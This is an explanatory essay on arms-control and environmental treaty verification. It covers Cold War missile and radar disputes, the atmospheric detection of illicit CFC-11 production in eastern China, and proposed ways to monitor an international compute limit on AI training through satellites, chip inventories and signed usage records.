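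In early 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two important listening posts in northern Iran that had recorded telemetry from missiles launched from Tyuratam in Soviet Kazakhstan. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who had helped design the 650-post seismic network in 1958, said it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II. China later agreed to host replacement stations near its western border.

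President Carter still signed the treaty that June. The loss gave the treaty's opponents in the Senate a strong argument, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended any realistic chance of ratification. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe SALT II as long as the other did, and they broadly kept to its numerical limits until 1986, when the United States exceeded one of them.

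### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American officials replied that it looked like the early-warning radars the Soviet Union was building elsewhere.

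Photographs made it easy to establish the radar's location, but not its purpose. The dispute continued for six years, and in that time the Soviet Union accused the United States of similar violations with its radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it.

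The United States found the radar by satellite before it could operate. The admission came after the Soviet leadership had changed and begun to publicly criticise its predecessors' policies, and was not the result of better photographs.

### Why inspections became acceptable

By then the Soviet Union had accepted far more than visits to one radar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the SS-20. Inspectors could visit missile bases and support facilities and watch the missiles being destroyed. START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection rules ran to 74 pages, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

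Under START I, inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which was the kind of access the United States had demanded in 1970. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning much about their design. Each side could make up to ten of these inspections a year. If one missile in ten had too many warheads, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty would have an 88 per cent chance.

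New technology does not explain this change. Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk used an X-ray machine to check that large containers did not hold banned missiles, but X-rays were not new. Counting covered warheads required little equipment, and governments could have agreed to it in 1970.

The weapons had changed somewhat, and inspections had become more useful because both treaties covered mobile missiles, which satellites could not count reliably. The INF Treaty's total ban also made verification simpler, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. These facts explain why inspections were needed, but they do not explain why the Soviet Union accepted them.

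Soviet politics explains that better. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. In 1986 his government let American scientists place seismometers near its main nuclear test site and accepted foreign inspections of large military exercises in Europe. The Soviet Union also had less weakness to hide than in Khrushchev's time, but it had matched the United States in missile numbers by the early 1970s and still refused inspections, so the change of leadership fits the timing much better.

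The American demand for unlimited inspection access carried little risk while Moscow was certain to refuse it. Once the Soviet Union became willing to accept it, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting their own bases and factories, and they dropped the demand.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, continued this system in a simpler form. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for data exchanges, notifications and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Each side then stopped sharing most of the treaty's data.

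The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues reported in April that nothing had replaced it. The United States and Russia could still photograph each other's silos, bases and submarines. But neither had a right to count the warheads on a missile, and the treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites had lapsed. They again relied on their own instruments, as in 1972, but without agreed limits on their missiles. The methods of inspection still existed, and both countries had decades of experience with them, but they had no agreement to use them.

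### Two properties of a technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), offer a general explanation of why some technologies are easier to limit than others. They consider two properties:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, monitors need more access to find a violation.
- **Integration** is how widely the technology is used in the civilian economy and across the armed forces. If it is high, the same access exposes more commercial and military secrets.

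Agreement is hardest when a technology is both difficult to distinguish and highly integrated, because monitors need deep access and governments have the most to lose by granting it. Negotiators have a better chance when only one of these problems is present, because they may be able to monitor from a distance or allow inspections that reveal little else.

Missile silos are easy to verify because a deep, reinforced shaft with a heavy lid has no ordinary civilian use and stands apart from industry. The Krasnoyarsk radar was harder to distinguish, because a radar that tracks satellites needs similar equipment to one that warns of missile attack. But it was a single isolated site, so the Soviet government could let visitors in without exposing much else.

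MIRVs show a limit of the framework. They are plainly military and hardly part of the civilian economy, yet nobody could see them from outside. Monitors also need the distinguishing feature to be visible, or at least to be revealed by something they can observe, such as a flight test.

Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. Medicine and weapons need the same organisms, as Britain pointed out in 1968, and hospitals, universities, drug companies and food producers use much of the same equipment. Inspectors would therefore need to examine work in detail at a very large number of sites, where they might learn valuable trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, although states still agreed to the ban. The framework is better at predicting what kind of verification governments will accept than whether they will sign a treaty.

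## How air measurements exposed illicit CFC-11

In 1987, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each government reports how much it produces, but the parties never built a system to catch one another cheating. About thirty years after the agreement, scientists sampling the air for research found that someone was probably making CFC-11 that no government had reported.

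### What the Montreal Protocol requires

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly as a propellant in spray cans and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so it drifts up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, report that the gas still supplies a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere.

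The 1987 text required only a partial cut in CFCs, but the parties later changed this to a full phase-out. The ban on CFC-11 has applied in developed countries since 1996 and worldwide since 2010, according to the Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*. It covers production and consumption (defined as production plus imports minus exports) but not emissions. Old buildings and refrigerators still contain large amounts of CFC-11, which slowly leaks out. Their owners are allowed to keep it, so finding the gas in the air does not prove that anyone has broken the treaty.

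Every country has ratified the protocol. Each sends annual figures to the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, and these must include any CFC that factories use up in making other chemicals or produce by accident. A committee of parties deals with missing or inconsistent reports, but the Secretariat has no inspectors of its own. The reports can expose some cheating, because one country's exports should match another's imports, but not a secret factory that sells only to customers at home. According to the reports, the phase-out of CFC-11 succeeded, with world production falling from 31,800 tonnes in 2002 to 300 in 2012 and almost nothing in 2013.

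### Networks built for science

Two networks have measured CFC-11 at remote sites since the 1970s. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one from a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Universities and government institutes in several countries run the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). Both began before the treaty existed, to study how long such gases last and how air moves around the world rather than to check on governments.

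NOAA's evidence on CFC-11 came from 12 sites, including Alert in Arctic Canada, Mauna Loa in Hawaii, American Samoa and the South Pole. About once a week, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction and send them to Boulder. There, a gas chromatograph pushes the air through a tube that delays each gas by a different amount, so the gases reach the detector one at a time. Six of the sites also have instruments that analyse the air several times a day.

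In 2016 there were about 230 molecules of CFC-11 in every trillion molecules of air, or 230 parts per trillion (ppt). Even at this low concentration, the two flasks in a pair typically agreed to within about 0.25 ppt, or 0.1 per cent.

### From a concentration to an emission

To work out how much CFC-11 people are releasing, scientists compare how fast the amount in the air is changing with how fast sunlight destroys it. The simplest version treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

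yearly change in the amount = yearly emissions − (amount ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime of CFC-11 is the average time a molecule survives in the atmosphere. If it is 57.5 years, a value Montzka and colleagues used, sunlight destroys about 1.7 per cent (1/57.5) of the gas each year. Emissions equal the amount destroyed plus the yearly change in the amount in the atmosphere.

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt), or 0.85 per cent, a year, so it averaged about 247 ppt. One ppt throughout the atmosphere corresponds to roughly 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11. The air therefore held about 5.9 million tonnes, and the total was shrinking by about 50,000 tonnes a year. Sunlight was destroying about 103,000 tonnes a year, so people must have been releasing about 53,000. Montzka and colleagues, who used a more detailed model, got 54,000.

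From mid-2015 to mid-2017, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by only 1.0 part per trillion (ppt) a year. At 230 ppt, the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of the gas. Sunlight destroyed about 96,000 tonnes a year, but the total shrank by only 24,000, so emissions must have risen to about 72,000 tonnes a year.

Emissions could grow by a third during these years while the concentration of CFC-11 in the air kept falling, because sunlight was still destroying more of the gas than people released. The sign of trouble was that the decline slowed. Scientists had expected the concentration to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, as production ended and old foam gradually had less gas left to release.

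Estimates of the lifetime of CFC-11 range from 43 to 67 years. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range.

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 (tonnes a year) | Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 (tonnes a year) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 87,000 | 104,000 | 17,000 |
| 57.5 years | 53,000 | 72,000 | 19,000 |
| 67 years | 38,000 | 58,000 | 20,000 |

Estimates of total CFC-11 emissions depend heavily on how long the gas is assumed to last in the atmosphere. A wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods by nearly the same amount, so it hardly changes the estimated rise between them. The scientists could therefore be much more certain that emissions had risen than about their total size.

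Montzka's team published a smaller rise for 2014 to 2016, of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Their model had separate boxes for the northern lower atmosphere, the southern lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. The one-box answer also changes by about 5,000 tonnes if the rate of decline is off by 0.2 ppt a year. Some of NOAA's instruments had disagreed with AGAGE's by that much between 2008 and 2012, until NOAA revised its calibration. It therefore helped to have two independent networks, and three measurement systems within NOAA's.

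The method can also miss small sources. Sampling errors made the estimate of each year's global emissions uncertain by about 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, so a secret factory that released 1,000 tonnes a year would not have stood out.

### Ruling out the weather and old foam

Weaker air currents could also have slowed the decline, even with no new emissions. These currents carry CFC-11 up to the part of the stratosphere where sunlight destroys it, so if they weakened, more would remain below. The one-box model cannot account for this because it assumes a fixed lifetime for CFC-11.

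Montzka's team therefore compared the two hemispheres. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a gas that people are still releasing is more concentrated in the north. After 2012 the north-south difference in CFC-11 grew by about 50 per cent. Slower mixing could also have caused this, but only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Measurements of two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, indicated that the mixing time had changed by less than 10 per cent.

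CFC-12 and CFC-113 provided a second comparison. Sunlight also destroys these long-lived gases in the stratosphere, so a lasting change in the air currents should have affected them as well. Neither gas's decline slowed as much or as persistently as CFC-11's.

The team also ran detailed computer models of the atmosphere using the winds of those years. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow, so the winds could explain only part of the observations. Because of that part, the team warned that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half its estimate. Later work with data from both networks found that the winds had a smaller effect, and put the rise at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year.

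The other innocent explanation was that the CFC-11 was leaking from old foam. In 2008 the world's foam and equipment held an estimated 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11, and emissions that year equalled about 4 per cent of that amount. Without new production, the store would have shrunk to just over a million tonnes by 2015, and that year's emissions would have equalled more than 6 per cent of it. Old foam could therefore explain the emissions only if it had begun to leak a much larger share of its remaining CFC-11 each year.

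Demolishing buildings might have raised emissions, since it releases CFC-11 from their insulation. But developed countries used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, so the rise should have appeared there first, yet emissions in the United States fell between 2008 and 2014. The team also considered CFC-11 that factories make by accident while producing other chemicals, but expected the amounts to be small and thought that factories would capture most of it.

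That left new production. This argument by elimination is weakest on foam, because estimates of how much CFC-11 remains in old products and how fast it escapes are very uncertain. Montzka and colleagues therefore wrote that the evidence "suggests" unreported production. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the study, was blunter, calling it "rogue production" in comments to the Associated Press (2018).

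The paper reporting the finding appeared in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. In 2016 Montzka's group had presented the uneven decline at two scientific meetings, still asking in its titles whether air movements might be responsible. Montzka called the finding "the most surprising and unexpected observation I've made in my 27 years", according to Big Think's *Scientists shocked by massive emissions of a banned, ozone-destroying chemical*.

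### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring the global total because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but mixing also erases most of the evidence of where a gas came from. Measurements at Mauna Loa gave only a partial clue to the source of the CFC-11. In autumn, winds sometimes carry polluted air there from eastern Asia, and samples of that air contain more HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts. After 2012, but not before, the samples with more of these chemicals also contained more CFC-11.

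The ratios between the gases gave a rough estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from China, 10,000 to 35,000 more than in 2008 and 2009. Montzka's team did not treat this as a firm attribution. Hawaii is thousands of kilometres from China, and the calculation assumed that the gases came from the same places.

Better evidence came from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and on Hateruma, an island in Japan's far south-west. Both take frequent measurements, so they can catch plumes from industrial areas that may pass within hours. Their records show a smooth baseline, the level in clean air, with sharp peaks when a plume arrives. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found that the peaks had grown since 2013. AGAGE and NOAA stations elsewhere showed no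 such growth. Rigby told Science News, in *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, that the signals at those stations were consistent with declining emissions near them.

A peak shows that there is a source upwind, but not where it is or how large. To find out, the researchers used weather records to run a wind model backwards from each measurement, tracing where the air had been over the previous days. The model also calculated how far emissions from each place would have raised the reading.

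To see how this locates a source, suppose that two industrial areas, A and B, lie upwind of a station. On Monday the air has passed only over A, and according to the model, every 1,000 tonnes a year from A adds 2 ppt. If the peak is 10 ppt, A must be emitting 5,000 tonnes a year. On Thursday the air has passed over both, and every 1,000 tonnes a year adds 1 ppt if it comes from A and 3 ppt if from B. If the peak is 11 ppt, A's 5,000 tonnes account for 5 ppt and B for the other 6, so B must be emitting 2,000 tonnes a year.

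The real calculation uses years of readings and divides the land into many small areas. Both the readings and the wind model contain errors, so no set of emissions fits all the readings exactly. Researchers therefore start with a rough guess at the emissions from each area and use the readings to correct it. If air from an area rarely reaches a station, the final estimate for that area is mostly the initial guess.

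Scientists checked for this in a 2021 follow-up. The results agreed across four versions of the calculation and two starting guesses, one that spread emissions evenly over the land and another that spread them according to population.

Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, more than double the earlier rate. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. No other east Asian country showed a significant increase, nor did any other region with stations close enough to detect one.

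### The part nobody could place

Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. This is a minimum because the two stations, Gosan and Hateruma, could reliably measure emissions only from an area that holds about 35 per cent of China's population. Factories further west or south might have contributed without producing clear peaks at either station.

The rest of the increase could also have come from another continent. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. The same would have been true of sources in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa, where there were no suitable stations.

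The two island stations were downwind of Shandong and Hebei partly by luck, since nobody had put them there to police the treaty. Their measurements required no permission from Beijing because the CFC-11 drifted across the border, as debris from nuclear tests does.

The treaty bans production, but air measurements detect only the gas that escapes, a limitation that more stations would not remove. Foam makers lose roughly 17 to 50 per cent of the gas while blowing the foam, and the rest stays in the bubbles and leaks out over decades. To explain the extra emissions of 2013 to 2018, secret factories would have had to make roughly 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. The range is wide because nobody knew what kinds of foam the manufacturers were making or how much gas they lost. For comparison, the reported CFC-11 production of all developing countries combined peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year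 in the late 1990s.

### Factories and inspections

Air measurements could trace the emissions to a province but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China soon after Montzka's paper appeared in 2018. The group says in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that it found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by makers of insulating foam, mostly in the area that Rigby's team later identified. The New York Times also reported continued production and use.

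These investigations found people who admitted to using the gas and a reason for doing so, neither of which the atmospheric data could provide. As CFCs were phased out, many foam makers had switched to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone. The treaty began to restrict HCFCs in developing countries in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions started to rise. Dialogue Earth reports that some manufacturers may have gone back to CFC-11 to avoid moving to the next generation of substitutes. If so, the new limits on HCFCs helped cause violations of the ban on CFC-11. But the investigators could not establish how much CFC-11 the industry was using, so both their evidence and the measurements were needed.

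China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, announced stricter enforcement and closed some illegal factories. But the inspectors found much less CFC-11 production than the measurements implied. The published evidence does not show whether operators had stopped or dismantled their equipment before the inspectors came, or whether the inspectors missed the larger plants.

The treaty's bodies reacted more slowly and in general terms. When the parties met in November 2018, they asked their scientific and technical panels to report on the unexpected emissions, and asked governments to share relevant information and make sure the phase-out held. The decision did not name China, since Rigby's attribution was still six months away. A task force of technical experts finished its report in September 2019, when emissions were already falling.

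### The fall in emissions

Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 (± 6,000) tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank again, and at Mauna Loa CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other pollutants from eastern Asia. By early 2020 the concentration was dropping faster than at any time since measurements began. The change came too early for the COVID-19 pandemic to explain it.

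Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma, near eastern China, also showed the fall. Emissions from eastern China dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the level of 2014 to 2017. That accounts for about 60 per cent of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. As with the earlier rise, some of the change probably happened in places where the stations could not detect emissions.

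Measurements of two other gases strengthened the case that factories in eastern China had been making CFC-11, not just using it. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process can also yield CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, as expected if producers stopped first and foam makers kept using what they had already bought.

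That delay also makes it harder to say what ended the breach. It suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, and Montzka's paper did not appear until May 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the paper exposed the breach, perhaps because of earlier Chinese enforcement. Exposure and the later inspections may not have started the decline, but they probably made it faster and more complete.

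The illegal production also left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in new foam. The gas will leak out for decades, but the 2022 international assessment of the ozone layer projected no major effect on its recovery, provided that emissions stayed down. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

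### Gaps that remain

The scientists who traced the emissions wanted more stations to help find the next breach sooner. They wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the case had exposed shortcomings in the networks and should encourage governments to expand them. Governments were still discussing how to do this in 2026.

The parties took up the subject again in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they considered new stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South, and discussed who would run them, pay for them, share the data and bear liability. They could not agree on issues including the arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on proposals to improve licensing and reporting and to combat illegal trade. They did approve $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply with the treaty, although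 almost half of it was left over from earlier years.

The network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery is also shrinking, according to a September 2026 warning from the World Meteorological Organization reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). These stations do not necessarily sample CFCs, so the warning does not mean that a new source of CFC-11 would go unnoticed. The ozone layer itself is doing well. WMO (2026) ranks the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

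As with CFC-11, scientists find more HFC-23 in the air than governments' reports can account for. HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, does not harm ozone but is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the treaty controls. At Kigali the parties asked for further analysis and encouraged, but did not require, countries to share emission estimates based on measurements.

Chemical raw materials, or feedstocks, are another problem. The treaty lets factories make otherwise banned substances if they use them up in producing something else, on the assumption that little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found some feedstock CFCs entering the air in larger amounts than expected. According to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone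 layer's recovery by up to a decade. If so, these legal emissions would do more harm than the illegal CFC-11 appears to have done, and detecting treaty violations would not prevent them.

The next assessment may clarify some of this. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

### A treaty before its check

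The Montreal Protocol is evidence against the strict claim that there can be no agreement without verification technology. Scientists could already measure CFC-11 when governments adopted the protocol in 1987, so the parties had some ability to monitor it. But a global average could not have shown which country was cheating, and the treaty did not use it to judge compliance. The measurements that identified eastern China compare periods from 2008 onward, more than twenty years after the protocol was adopted.

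Governments could accept weak verification partly because cheating by one country did not put the others in danger. A foam maker that used CFC-11 saved some money, and the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly enough for other countries to respond, whereas a state that secretly built missiles might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Discovering a breach five years after it began was adequate for the CFC ban but would have been intolerable under SALT. Substitutes for CFCs also made the ban cheaper to comply with. The Biological Weapons Convention fits the same pattern, since states demanded little verification of a ban on something they did not greatly value.

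The protocol also does not fit version 2, the view that technology decides what an agreement covers. Instruments could measure emissions, but negotiators limited production and trade because governments can regulate factories and customs posts more easily than leaking foam. Scientists therefore had to infer the banned activity from emissions, which required uncertain estimates of foam and leakage.

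Governments' own reports did not reveal the breach, but they were necessary for finding it. Emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have been unremarkable in the late 1990s, when governments still reported tens of thousands of tonnes of legal production. That level later became suspicious only because every government claimed to be making almost none.

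## How a limit on AI training could be monitored

Suppose two states agree to declare every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. No such agreement exists, but the rule is simple enough to test proposed monitoring methods against. Each state would have to check that the other's declarations were accurate and complete. Completeness is harder to check, since inspectors cannot examine a data centre they do not know about.

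### Why compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms onto a disk and hide them, but chips must be made in a factory and need a building, electricity and cooling to run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a technical report from Oxford, that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms. They also expect chips to remain essential however AI methods change, because chips designed for AI far outperform ordinary ones.

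Few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors, that three companies supply the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

However, governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only an indirect measure of that. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. A compute limit avoids this problem by measuring something physical. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,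 would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, but they use a compute limit as a proxy because they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to do that.

### How long a training run takes

The compute of a run is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips of that speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

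With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take 900 days, or about two and a half years. A cheater could still finish it, but the model might be out of date by then.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four specified a level above which training would be illegal. The level was 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach each level at 40 per cent utilisation.

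| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A lower limit therefore requires monitors to find smaller hidden sites. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, they can largely ignore a site with 10,000 chips, which would need eight years to reach it. If the limit is 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in a month. Some proposals also require a licence or monitoring for smaller runs, a requirement closer to the duty to declare in the reference rule. The lowest threshold for these requirements is 10²² operations, which 16 H100s would reach in 18 days.

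### The proposed methods

| Method | What it observes | What else it may reveal | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | A country's total computing capacity | Yes, for large sites |
| Chip inventories and sales records | How many chips exist and who owns them | Customers, business plans, military purchases | In part |
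| Signed usage records from chips | What software a chip ran, and when | How a company or army uses its computers | Some chips have the basic features |
| Added hardware on data-centre networks | Data passing between chips | Little, if it keeps only fingerprints of the data | No |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the work matches the declaration | Code, data and weights, if security fails | No trusted facility exists |
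| Inspectors and interviews | Equipment, documents, what staff know | Trade and military secrets | Yes, but no treaty gives access |

### Satellite images and power use

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can therefore estimate a data centre's power from photographs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI did this in November 2026 for one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

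The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The analysts left out the north zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They found four buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones. They estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the four could supply their computers with 286 megawatts (MW). They also found signs that buildings were in use, including what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours that suggested moving fans. One building did not seem to be running yet. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, puts the power in use at 170 MW.

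A photograph cannot show which chips are inside, so the analysts used estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They assumed that chips went into use four months after their sale, and concluded that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips. These had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would need about 110 days for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or between two and eight months across the confidence interval.

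An estimate based on power alone would have been less accurate. A site full of H100s needs about 1 MW per thousand chips, whereas Horinger uses about twice as much power for the same computing capacity because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s would have overestimated its compute by a factor of two.

Photographs can also expose a broken rule. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but pictures taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. However, FAS considers satellite images much better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown sites or tracking activity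 at a finished one. Photographs also can't show whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' questions.

Small sites are also hard to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling towers look out of place on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to recognise smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a government could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

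Electricity records have a similar problem. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. Several hundred to more than a thousand data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, so a steady load of that size does not prove that a site is training AI. Other states would also need the local electricity company's cooperation to see the records.

China is especially hard to search. Published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi mapped more than 1,000 sites and arrived at a total of over 24,000 MW. A 10 MW site would be about 0.04 per cent of that, far too little to show up as a discrepancy in the national total.

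### Chip inventories and sales records

Sales records make it possible to count chips without first finding the buildings they are in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners have about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

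A million H100s could complete the run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in nine days. The missing chips probably belong to many owners, so a million is only an upper limit on the size of a secret data centre and does not show that one exists. But a million is ten times the number of chips in the example, so today's records cannot rule out an undeclared run.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres, although it had looked for just the largest centres.

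An agreement could make the count more reliable. Both states would first declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would then follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Tracking new chips is practical because few manufacturers make them, though Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei would also have to take part. Chips already sold would be harder to count, because a state could leave some out of its first declaration.

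Inventories also show little about who uses a chip, because many developers rent computing time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers, similar to the "know your customer" rules for banks. The resulting records would be valuable to a competitor, since they would show how fast each company was growing and what the armed forces were buying.

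Powerful gaming graphics cards are another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Including them would mean tracking a consumer product, but leaving them out would exempt a good deal of computing power.

### Signed usage records from chips

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show what they were doing. Over a year, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If their owner declares one run of 3 × 10²⁶, three-quarters of the year's work remains unexplained. It may have gone into answering users' questions, small experiments or three more large runs. Monitors would therefore need to know something about all of the work.

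One way to monitor a limit on AI training is for each chip to keep a record and sign it with a secret key stored inside the chip, so that any change to the record can be detected. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in which chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on.

The record can contain cryptographic commitments instead of the weights themselves. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer can calculate from any file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, but finding a different file that produces the same string is practically impossible. A developer could hand over the strings during training and keep the files secret. If a dispute arose later, the developer could produce the files and show that they matched the strings.

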